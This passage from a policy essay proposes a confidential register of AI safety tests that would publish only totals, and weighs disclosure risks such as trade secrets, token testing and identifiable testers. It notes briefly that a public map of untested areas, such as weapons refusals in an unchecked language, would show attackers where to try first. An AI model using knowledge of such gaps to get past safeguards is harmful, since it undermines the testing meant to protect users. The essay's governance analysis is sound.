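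Its proposals include a short list of what a shared verification record should contain: the assessing body, the scope of the testing, the findings, the risks that remain after safeguards, and a review date. The review date is a good addition to the fields above, because none of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined said when its findings would become obsolete. The list omits hours, funding and the plan behind a test, so countries that adopted it could compare their results and still not know whether they had divided the work well.

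### A register that publishes only totals

A confidential register could collect the missing fields. Testers would file a record for every test, and the register's staff would match duplicates and publish totals. California will do something similar for critical safety incidents, but not for tests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymized totals.

The invented comparison needs only totals. The register could show, without naming any model, that 6 of 40 cells were empty inside the agreement and 9 of 40 outside it. It could also show how many repeats were planned and how many hours went to each risk. The argument for publishing only totals is based on three worries about publishing everything.

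Dangerous details are the most serious of these but perhaps the easiest to handle, because a register doesn't need to include the questions in a bioweapons test or the weak points of a safety filter. An entry such as "biology, black-box, refusals off, 12 days" would help an attacker very little. The pattern of blanks is more sensitive. If a public table showed that nobody had checked whether a model refuses weapons requests in a certain language, an attacker would know to try that language first.

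Test records can expose trade secrets. A burst of tests in October can reveal a release planned for November, and an entry for an unnamed model reveals that the model exists. Delaying disclosure would solve much of this, because a record that is sensitive in October may be harmless by the following spring, when the model is public or the company has abandoned it.

Developers could also game a public list of gaps by running a one-day test in each empty cell. But publicity would also press them to run real tests, and Meta's reporting did become much fuller between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's Index. Publishing only totals would weaken both effects, because a company feels little embarrassment when a report says that "some developers" did not test for manipulation. The fields for method and hours would do more than secrecy to expose token tests.

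Totals can reveal who ran a test when few organizations contribute. If a company ran two of the quarter's three nuclear-risk tests, it can work out that a rival or a government ran the third. Statistical agencies often withhold small numbers for this reason, but here the small numbers show which risks are neglected. Publishing "fewer than three" would protect the testers reasonably well and still let a funder see that little nuclear-risk testing was done.

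The public would also have to trust whoever kept the register. The American center stopped publishing its research in 2026, and a similar body could also stop publishing the register. If the keeper also ran tests, it would be judging its own coordination. An outside auditor could check a sample of the entries against companies' files, some of which California and Illinois law will require them to keep for years.

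Totals alone wouldn't help anyone coordinate, because an evaluator who wants to fill a gap has to know which model and which risk it involves. Approved evaluators and funders would need to see the individual cells, while each developer would see only its own. For bias, privacy and other everyday harms in released models, there seems to be little reason to keep any of the record private. Confidential entries make more sense for weapons-related tests and for models the public doesn't know about.

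Two institutes could begin collecting this data without a register or a new law. Before their next joint test, they could write down which tests each will run, which ones they plan to repeat and why, and give a dated copy to a neutral third party. They could publish it after the model is released.
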